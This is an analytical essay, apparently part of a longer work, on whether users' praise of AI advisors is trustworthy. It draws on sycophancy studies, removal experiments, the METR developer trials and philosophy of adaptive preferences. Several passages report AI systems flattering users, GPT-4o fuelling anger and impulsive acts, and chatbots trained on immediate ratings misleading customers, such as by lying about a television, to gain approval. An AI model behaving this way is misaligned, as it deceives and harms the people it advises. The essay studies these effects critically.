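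In one study, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Their explanations seem honest and probably accurate, but they are about liking the chatbot, not benefiting from it.

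The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and felt better right afterwards. They also felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, although it kept no record of earlier conversations.

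The sycophantic group's emotional well-being was no better over the three weeks, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised people's standards for their friends and family. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

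The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was not one of the study's main outcomes. It is also a difference between two chatbots, so the neutral one may have raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. Still, people got no more measurable benefit from the chatbot they rated as more helpful. This weakens the hopeful finding from the trial of warmer and colder companions that ratings of helpfulness matched measured well-being fairly well.

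### When approval trains the advisor

Human advisors learn what their clients like, and some adjust their advice to suit. Developers can build the same tendency into an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. The system writes answers, people or a model of their preferences score them, and the developer changes the system to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

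Training a chatbot on user approval can improve its advice while making praise for that advice less informative. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 kinds of answer, half helpful and half useless. Users approve of 90% of the helpful kinds and 40% of the useless ones. The developer then trains the chatbot to give only the kinds users approve of.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful kinds of answer | 500 (users approve of 450) | 450 (users approve of all) |
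| Useless kinds of answer | 500 (users approve of 200) | 200 (users approve of all) |
| Share that are helpful | 50% | 69% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 2.25 | 1 |

Training has made the chatbot better by removing most of its useless answers. But users like all 200 useless answers that remain, so their approval no longer helps distinguish these from the helpful ones. Further training on approval could make the advice worse if the chatbot starts to produce new kinds of answers that please people without helping them.

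OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

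Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and it scored well on standard tests. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes made at once had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other evidence, in the two days after the release, before it decided to withdraw the update. So the episode shows that a trial group can like a model that its maker soon judges unfit to keep in use, but it doesn't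 show that companies should ignore what users say.

Training does not have to reward whatever users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over a user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share that took over the user's judgment. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such answers than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

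### Asking again once the outcome is known

One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advisor can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant can get a high rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has the resolution she needs. If she rates the assistant after the television arrives, the lie no longer improves its rating.

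Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Because waiting for real outcomes would have been slow and bad ones might have harmed people, they had another AI model play the customer, simulate the result of each decision and rate the advice. When they trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given immediately after its advice, its ratings rose but the simulated customers' decisions got worse, until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated customers instead rated the advice after learning how their purchases had turned out, both ratings and decisions improved.

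They then tried two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in an imaginary shopping task. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. The researchers scored each decision from −1 to 1. Buying something unsuitable scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
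|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings did not reflect that one chatbot was much worse than the other. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings had no detectable relationship with how good the users' decisions were. Among users of the chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight, people who had decided well tended to give higher first ratings. Training on hindsight therefore made first ratings more informative, presumably because the chatbot misled fewer people.

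The regretful Claude users gained hindsight naturally, by seeing how people responded to their messages. But the results of changing career may take years to appear, whereas a shopper can check a television against its description within minutes. A developer could simulate those years, as Liang and colleagues simulated purchases, but would need a model that could predict how a particular person's life would go. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long and complicated chains of cause and effect would require a more flexible method.

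Hindsight also helps only if the user can recognise a bad outcome. Some Claude users lost money or relationships after acting on false beliefs, and most of them kept those beliefs. Other users may judge the outcome by standards the advisor gave them. Self-justification is probably also stronger outside the experiment, because people in the shopping task spent only imaginary money.

Even in hindsight, users also can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Liang and colleagues could score every decision against the alternatives only because they knew each product's features and price.

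## Going without: ChatGPT users and software developers

A shopper who learns how her purchase turned out still doesn't know how she would have done without the chatbot. Researchers can get closer to an answer with a removal experiment, in which they randomly assign some existing users to go without a service for a time and compare them with users who keep it. For a group of long-term users, this provides roughly the comparison that a person with glasses makes every night when she takes them off.

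In most of the chatbot trials described so far, researchers gave a chatbot to people who might never have sought one out. A removal experiment starts with people who chose the service and have fitted their lives around it, the same people whose testimony is in doubt. But it estimates how they do after losing the service, which may differ from how they would have done had they never used it. If a counsellor has taught a client to cope with panic attacks, the client will still be able to cope during a month without sessions, so the experiment will not detect that benefit.

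### What happened when people gave up Facebook

The best-known removal experiments concern Facebook. It is not an advisor, but its users are equally attached to it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied people who deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Without Facebook, they spent more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends, and their well-being rose. They also knew less about the news, so Facebook had been doing them some good.

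The month without Facebook also lowered the value people placed on it, and they kept using it much less afterwards. A valuation is a form of testimony because it expresses how much a user thinks she would lose by giving something up. These users may have learned that they had overestimated the loss, or the month may have weakened a habit, so that they had less to lose than before.

A much larger study followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups gave up the platform for at least a week, both saw themselves as taking part in a study of going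 without. This reduced the risk that one group would drop out more often or give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

Staying off Facebook for the extra five weeks improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, and chance is a more plausible explanation there because the researchers tested dozens of outcomes. When they analyzed the same data with standard methods that don't rely on random assignment, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions.

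People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Facebook with whatever people did instead, as any estimate of benefit must. Someone who loses an AI assistant may likewise turn to a search engine or a colleague, or go without help.

Fewer than 1% of people who saw an invitation took part, so the results may not apply to users in general. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

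### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection, so they were not mainly looking for company.

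The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

| Outcome | Difference between the two-week and one-day groups | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
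|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | 0.10 SD lower | 3% |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | 0.16 SD lower | 2% |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher | 2% |
| Contact with people in person | 0.18 SD higher | 2% |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher | 5% |
| Daily time spent working | 0.05 SD lower | 58% |

Mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly, and the drop in loneliness was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time.

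Some participants said they had asked people for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. About 8% of the two-week group mentioned this kind of help without being asked about it specifically. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a change that was mixed or for the worse.

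Users would probably leave this loss out of ordinary testimony. A woman asked whether ChatGPT has improved her life will probably think of the reports it helped her finish. She has little reason to think of the questions she no longer asks her brother, and she may not have noticed that she stopped.

The study also doesn't show that ChatGPT made its users worse off overall, because it measured how long they worked, not how much they got done. Someone who worked the same eight hours without AI may have finished less, and if so, she was right to say that it helped her with her job.

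Loneliness fell further among people who had held their accounts for longer, which is the most relevant result for long-term users. The researchers suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to losing access. The amount of time people spent on AI each day made no difference, which is some evidence against the theory that AI takes up time and questions that would otherwise go to other people. If that theory were right, the heaviest users should have gained the most contact when they stopped. Daily use was self-reported, though, and errors in those reports could hide a real link.

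### Can the loneliness result be trusted?

Participants knew which group they were in, and only they could report how lonely they felt. Someone who agrees to give up AI for two weeks may expect to see more of her friends and describe her life accordingly. The one-day control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one day without AI doesn't raise the same expectations as fourteen. However, people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too, and participants didn't.

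The follow-up results are another reason for caution. Two weeks after the study, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records are noisy, cover only some participants and leave out other AI services, so the self-reports may still be right. But if the two-week group's AI use had largely returned to normal, continued low use can't explain why they were still less lonely. They may have kept up new social habits, or taking part in the study may still have affected their answers.

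The two groups also dropped out at different rates. In the main study, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because participants received $80 for completing the two weeks but only $5.71 for the single day. People with busy social lives may have been the most likely to drop out when the pay was so low, which would make the one-day group look lonelier than it was.

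A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the one-day group had stayed at the same rate as the other, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of those who finished. To create the whole difference of 0.10 SD, they would have had to be less lonely than the people who stayed by

0.10 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.74 SD

A gap that large is unlikely. But the margin of error around the 0.10 estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so a gap of less than a tenth of an SD would be enough to make chance a reasonable explanation. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in a separate analysis and got similar estimates.

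The study also left out anyone who wouldn't give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and counted 2,895 as willing to accept that amount. Those who refused may have been the people AI helps most, those most dependent on it, or both. The trials of Alcoholics Anonymous similarly missed its most committed members.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no say in the study's design or the decision to publish, and the main finding is unfavorable to its product. The study is moderate evidence that everyday use of AI makes people slightly lonelier, and stronger evidence that most users who are willing to stop can go two weeks without an AI assistant and feel no worse for it.

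### Developers who felt faster than they were

Software developers are unusually useful witnesses because they work on separate tasks that researchers can time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

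Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

The measured times came from the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, many of which the researchers could check against screen recordings. The developers' records of individual tasks therefore contradicted their overall impression. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they could not judge how much difference AI made, the same weakness that the employment trials found in people's judgments about job training.

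When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its work or doing nothing visible on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort. That may have made the time feel shorter, in which case they would have been right that AI made their work more pleasant.

The trial was small, and the slowdown could have been as little as 2% or as much as 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The developers already knew their large, complicated projects extremely well, which gave them knowledge the AI lacked. In unfamiliar code or a new project, the same tools might have saved a lot of time.

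### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more developers were now declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The study had data on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

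| Who and when | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves developers time, but neither rules out the possibility that it has no effect. METR (2026) thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

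Withholding tasks like these can hide most of a real benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. If she submits only the first 60, the trial will find a saving of 5%, whereas the true average is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to say no. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, though it thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier.

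In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data. AI saved an estimated 6% of the time on all tasks, and 12% on those where the developers had predicted a large saving before the coin toss. So the developers seem to have had some sense of where AI would help most. We can't tell from this how far to trust their estimates of the size of the saving.

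Those estimates have become very large. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean saving two thirds of the time. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, people can correct their testimony to some extent when they know how others have gone wrong, although the staff might have overcorrected.

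Tools have improved much since the first trial, when developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. By late 2026, AI agents working alone often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2025 slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate what developers gain now, but it is still good evidence that competent people can use a tool for dozens of hours and be wrong about whether it speeds them up.

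Even a developer who is right about her own speed may overestimate what her employer gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both AI coding assistants and AI agents made people more productive at writing code, but output of finished software did not rise to match. When developers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the new code and sent more of it back for changes. Because colleagues do much of this extra checking, a developer who judges the tool by how quickly she writes code can miss it.

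Developers who refused to work without AI gave up money, so their refusal is a stronger statement than praise. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports that many developers say they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% pay rise. Such choices show how much developers want AI, but people may be reluctant to give up a tool even when it slows them down, although a large benefit would be the obvious reason for wanting it. After the 2025 trial, in which developers as a group were slower with AI, one developer also said he would be unlikely to take part again because he didn't want to give up AI on half his work. He may have been one of the few whom AI had made faster.

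### The withdrawal problem

One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison suggests that going without can also mislead people when stopping is unpleasant at first. Anyone who judges a habit by the first few days without it will then think it is beneficial, even if it does nothing or does harm.

The answer can depend on the timing of the measurement. In an invented example, a smoker's mood averages 6.0 out of 10 for as long as she smokes.

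| Time since quitting | Her mood | Apparent effect of smoking on mood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 weeks | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| 6 weeks | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 months | 6.6 | −0.6 |

If researchers took away a smoker's cigarettes for two weeks, both they and she would conclude that smoking improved her mood. They would find that she was better off without cigarettes only if they kept measuring for longer.

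Many smokers say that cigarettes calm them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Smoking Cessation and Changes in Anxiety and Depression in Adults*, explain how each cigarette can calm a smoker even if smoking doesn't make her calmer overall. Her nicotine levels start to fall soon after she finishes a cigarette, which can make her irritable, anxious and low. The next cigarette relieves those feelings, so she concludes that smoking helps her cope with stress. She has compared smoking with going without thousands of times, far more often than any therapy client could make the same comparison with therapy, but she has only ever gone without long enough to feel the early stages of withdrawal.

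Researchers have to wait for this stage to pass. In *Change in mental health after smoking cessation*, Taylor, McNeill and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that compared people who quit with people who carried on. The 26 studies measured mental health before quitting and at least six weeks afterwards, typically at six months (HealthDay, 2014). Participants smoked an average of about 20 cigarettes a day. Those who quit improved significantly more than those who didn't, whether or not they had a diagnosed illness.

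Later research supports this. *An application of the stress-diathesis model* describes a newer review of 102 studies, in which people who stopped smoking improved on average in anxiety, depression, stress, positive feelings and quality of life. The improvements in depression and anxiety were at least as large as the benefit of antidepressants over a placebo in trials. Wu and colleagues found improvements among 4,260 adults, including those with psychiatric disorders.

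The comparison with antidepressants makes quitting look better than it should, because the antidepressant trials assigned people at random, whereas smokers mostly decide for themselves whether to quit and then succeed or fail. People who feel better after stopping may stay off cigarettes while people who feel worse go back to them, a possibility that Taylor, McNeill and Aveyard (2015) raise in *Does deterioration in mental health after smoking cessation predict relapse to smoking?* Crabb, Allen and Taylor (2025) note in *What if I fail?* that failed attempts to quit are common and often bring guilt and frustration. Those feelings could also make a comparison group of continuing smokers look worse.

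Regression to the mean may also contribute. In *Psychological outcomes of smoking cessation supported by telemedicine in real-world clinical practice*, a study of 500 smokers, the median depression score of the 180 who quit fell from 13 to 7 in six months, while the others' fell from 11 to 9. The quitters started two points worse, so regression to the mean could explain some of their larger drop. But even if half of that two-point gap would have closed anyway, that would explain only one of the four extra points by which they improved.

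In *Mental Health Improved with Smoking Cessation* (2014), an interview about the 2014 review, the researchers said that quitting probably caused the improvement, but a large trial would be needed to be sure. They proposed randomly offering some smokers special help to stop, the method researchers used to study Alcoholics Anonymous. The evidence is already strong enough to show that smokers' testimony about calm is a poor reason to think smoking is good for their nerves, because the results would be hard to explain if cigarettes protected people from anxiety in the long run.

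Nobody has shown that giving up an AI assistant causes anything like nicotine withdrawal, although the users who mourned GPT-4o were distressed to lose it. If the ChatGPT users had a difficult first week without it, that would have made AI look better than it is, so withdrawal can't explain why they became less lonely. It might explain why their mood didn't improve, if early frustration cancelled out some gain. In the daily surveys, the difference between the groups in social contact was still growing when the study ended, so two weeks may have been too short.

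METR's design is more exposed to the problem. Because the coin toss decided each task separately, a developer might work without AI on Monday and have it back on Tuesday, so she never had time to get used to working without it. If she was out of practice or kept reaching for a tool that wasn't there, her tasks without AI took longer than they would have taken a developer who had never relied on it. That would exaggerate the benefit of AI, while the tasks that developers held back would hide some of it, and the data aren't enough to tell which error is larger. METR has considered assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it, which would give people time to adjust, but it expects that even more of them would then refuse to take part.

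## Can a person whom the advisor has changed still judge it?

The ChatGPT users who went without AI for two weeks could judge those weeks by much the same standards as the two weeks before. But years with an advisor can change a person's standards. A client may come to care less about promotion and more about her friends, partly because of what her counsellor said, and then thank him for a life she would once have found disappointing. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through cases that don't involve advisors.

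### Mill's competent judge

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed ranking pleasures by quality by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, Mill considers it the better pleasure, and he thinks nobody else is qualified to overrule them.

A person judging between two pleasures must still be able to enjoy both, not just have tried them. Mill thought that many people lose their taste for higher pleasures through lack of time and opportunity, and turn to lower ones because they can no longer enjoy anything else, so he did not count their preference as a competent judgment.

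A woman of 50 who has seen a counsellor since she was 30 has lived both with and without one, so she seems to meet Mill's standard for a competent judge. But she doesn't know what living without one would be like at 50. If she has also lost the habit of making decisions alone, she can no longer experience that life at its best, so she does not meet the standard for judging it.

The standard has two problems. Mill trusts Socrates over a contented fool because Socrates knows both sides, but Socrates has never been a contented fool, and philosophy has probably left him unable to enjoy that life. Mill could also dismiss anyone who knows both pleasures and picks the lower one by saying they must have lost the capacity for the higher. If the choice itself is the only evidence of that loss, then anyone who disagrees with Mill is disqualified as a judge.

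In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill disputed the claim that women accepted men's authority willingly, pointing out that many were petitioning Parliament for the vote. The rest, he argued, had learned from early childhood that submission was their duty and their nature, and wives depended on their husbands for almost everything. Such training would produce contentment whether or not the arrangement was good for them, so their contentment was weak evidence that it was. Mill thought nobody could know what women would want until they were free to find out, and he did not infer that every contented wife was secretly miserable.

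### The fox and the widows

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is the standard example of an adaptive preference, one shaped by a person's narrowed options rather than by what would be good for her. Elster distinguished the fox's change, which he doesn't choose, from deliberately training oneself to want less. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it may only have got used to it, but if she would still prefer the city after moving back, she has probably learned something.

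LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster's idea concerns only how a preference arises, not any objective standard of well-being, so it can apply even if the grapes really were sour. The economist Amartya Sen starts instead from people who are plainly badly off. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argues that deprived people often protect themselves from disappointment by "cutting desires to shape", so measures of happiness may barely reflect their hardship.

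Sen's best-known illustration is a 1944 survey of Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen took this to mean that they had come to accept discomfort and illness as a normal part of life.

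The eighteenfold difference has other possible explanations. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, or less willing to complain to an official. Some may not have answered for themselves, since in Indian health surveys one member of a household often reports on the others. The widows' answers are also usually compared with the general condition of widows, not with a doctor's findings on the same women. In a 2004 national survey, by contrast, older widows reported about 13% more illness than older widowers.

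Sen (1992) gives broader evidence in *Objectivity and Position*, which compares Indian states. People in Kerala lived past 70 on average, against 57 for India as a whole, but they reported the most illness. People in Bihar reported very little illness and died much younger. Sen argues that schooling and regular contact with doctors make people healthier and also better at noticing what is wrong with them. He adds that Indian women up to the age of about 35 to 40 had higher death rates than men, while typically reporting no more illness. These comparisons are better evidence than the Singur figures because death rates don't depend on how people see themselves. They still aren't conclusive, since a group can have more illness than another and still live longer. In rich countries, for example, women tend to report more illness than men and live longer.

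Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, tested whether disadvantaged people report less illness, as Sen's argument might suggest. In survey data from 2014, disadvantaged people reported more. An earlier analysis by Subramanian and colleagues had similarly found that the odds of reporting an illness were about 1.5 times as high for people without schooling as for people with more education.

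These results count against the simple view that deprived people don't notice they are ill, but they are compatible with a milder view, that poor people underreport illness more than rich people do. Suppose that 60% of poor people are ill and half of those say so, while 25% of rich people are ill and four fifths of those say so. Then 30% of the poor and 20% of the rich report illness, even though the poor underreport it more. Since the milder view is compatible with the poor reporting either more or less illness than the rich, testing it requires an independent measure of illness, which a survey of self-reports can't supply.

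### When the change produces the approval

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, and they tell you that you can't understand what it is like until you become one. Their testimony is unanimous and sincere, and they have lived as both humans and vampires. But becoming vampires may have given them the tastes they now judge it by.

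Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of an unfamiliar fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a child, Paul's main real-life example, can be both.

Years of advice can work the same way. In the invented example below, a client's life with a counsellor scores 5 out of 10 for career and 8 for friendship, while her life without one scores 8 for career and 4 for friendship. At first she gives career 80% of the weight, but after ten years of sessions she gives it 20%.

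| Who is judging | Life with the counsellor | Life without him |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self (career 80%, friendship 20%) | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Later self (career 20%, friendship 80%) | 7.4 | 4.8 |

The two selves agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. A different counsellor might instead make a client who cares mostly about friendship more ambitious, and by the same table the client would then prefer the high-powered life by 7.2 to 5.6. Two counsellors who push clients in opposite directions can therefore both receive sincere praise.

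The earlier self isn't clearly a better judge, even though her standards didn't come from the counsellor. Those standards had a source too, perhaps ambitious parents. She also has no experience of the life she is rejecting, so she fails Mill's test more badly than the later self does. And if an earlier self's disapproval were enough to show that a change was no benefit, hardly any education could count as one. A man who learns to read at 40 may come to value books he once thought a waste of time, and few people would trust his earlier opinion over his later one.

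The later self has drawbacks as a judge too. She probably remembers her old life as worse than she found it at the time, just as the students on the study-skills course remembered their old ratings as worse than they were. She may also have lost the ability to enjoy what she gave up.

Neither self has a general right to overrule the other, but they can agree. If the counsellor had helped the client make friends without holding back her career, so that she scored 8 for both, her earlier self would have rated her life 8 rather than 7.2, and her later self would have rated it 8 rather than 4.8. Praise is therefore most convincing when it concerns something the user wanted before she met the advisor and still wants. A client who came for help with panic attacks and no longer has them can be pleased without having changed her values, although she may still be wrong about what stopped the attacks.

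### Asking the advisor to vouch for itself

A related difficulty arises even if the user's deepest values stay the same. Suppose a counsellor teaches a client that healthy people set firm boundaries. The client stops answering her mother's calls, counts this as progress, and concludes that counselling works. Her conclusion depends on the counsellor's own theory of progress.

William Alston called this kind of reasoning epistemically circular in a 1986 paper. His main example was sense perception. Someone could try to show that her eyesight is reliable by listing many occasions on which she seemed to see something and it was there. She knows those things were there only because she saw them, even though her conclusion isn't among her premises, as it would be in a logically circular argument. A crystal-ball gazer could defend the crystal ball in the same way, by consulting it about its own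 record. Wittgenstein similarly described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

Alston thought that nobody can check basic sources such as perception and memory without relying on them at some point, and that people may reasonably go on using them. This argument is a poor defence of long-term users' trust in an advisor, because people have no substitute for perception as a whole, whereas a client can check her advisor against her friends' views, her bank balance and her own record of how she slept before anyone advised her.

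The circularity is usually partial, so a listener can ask which parts of the praise depend on the advisor's own ideas. A client who says "I have much better boundaries" is relying almost entirely on the counsellor's theory, while one who says "I quarrel less with my sister" is relying on it much less. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversation highly were probably using those beliefs to judge it.

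An advisor can also fail by its own standards. If a client accepts everything her counsellor taught her about boundaries and still finds that he has not helped her set any, her complaint is strong evidence against him, because she judged him by the standard most favourable to him.

### The case for believing people

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. Many disabled people say that they value their disability and would not choose to lose it. Others often dismiss this testimony as adaptive preference, saying that these people have merely adjusted to misfortune. Barnes objects that this reply assumes disability is a misfortune, which is what the testimony disputes. Someone equally convinced that being gay was a misfortune could use the same reasoning to dismiss what contented gay people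 say.

Mill's test supports her, because people who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, while the non-disabled people who doubt them usually have not. Paul's problem applies to those who became disabled, since disability may have changed what they value, but it applies equally to the doubters, whose own bodies shaped their idea of a good life.

The case of the Singur widows is different because hardly anyone disputes that hunger and untreated illness are bad for people, and the widows didn't either. So a listener can think they under-reported illness without assuming anything they would have denied.

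Serene Khader is more willing to call some preferences adaptive, but she resists the idea that people who have them are too damaged to judge. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably change it in better ones. Such a person may still be thinking clearly. A woman who eats last may do so because a quarrel with her husband's family would be worse for her than eating less. She has made the best of bad options, and we would be wrong to infer that she enjoys being hungry or that she can't reason about her life. Khader also stresses that adaptation tends to be selective, so the same woman may be a shrewd judge of her children's schooling. Outsiders should therefore work out with her what she would want if she had more options, not decide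 for her.

The same could be true of someone who praises a chatbot because it is the only company available at night. She may know exactly what it lacks and mean only that it is better than no company, and she may be right about that.

Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker of *Against Gullibility*) describes how listeners can wrong a speaker by discounting her testimony too readily. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition. He misses the truth and wrongs her by refusing to treat her as someone who can know things.

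Not all doubt is unjust in this way, since Fricker does not count innocent mistakes about someone's credibility as testimonial injustice. But prejudice can easily be mistaken for methodological caution. Someone who explains away a lonely widow's praise of her AI companion, but accepts an executive's praise of his £400-an-hour coach, is probably responding to who the speakers are.

### When it is fair to discount praise

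A critic can explain users' praise as a sign that they depend on the advisor, and their complaints as a sign that they are starting to see their dependence. Karl Popper criticized psychoanalytic theories for the same flexibility, saying they could explain equally well why one man would drown a child and another would die trying to save it. No user's report could refute the critic's theory, so none can support it either. If people would praise the advisor whether or not they depended on it, their praise isn't evidence that they do.

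A listener can fairly discount a user's praise only for a reason she could have given before hearing it. The trials in which people misjudged job training provide such a reason, because they concern a type of judgement and would apply equally to a user who said the training had done nothing. The claim that anyone who likes the advisor must be deluded isn't a fair reason, because it dismisses the user's judgement for being favourable.

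A reason to doubt clients' testimony should also apply only to the claims its evidence covers. Proof that clients misjudge their investment returns is no reason to doubt them when they say they sleep better. Sen similarly allows that a doctor can hardly overrule a patient about whether she has pain or nausea, because these are part of being ill.

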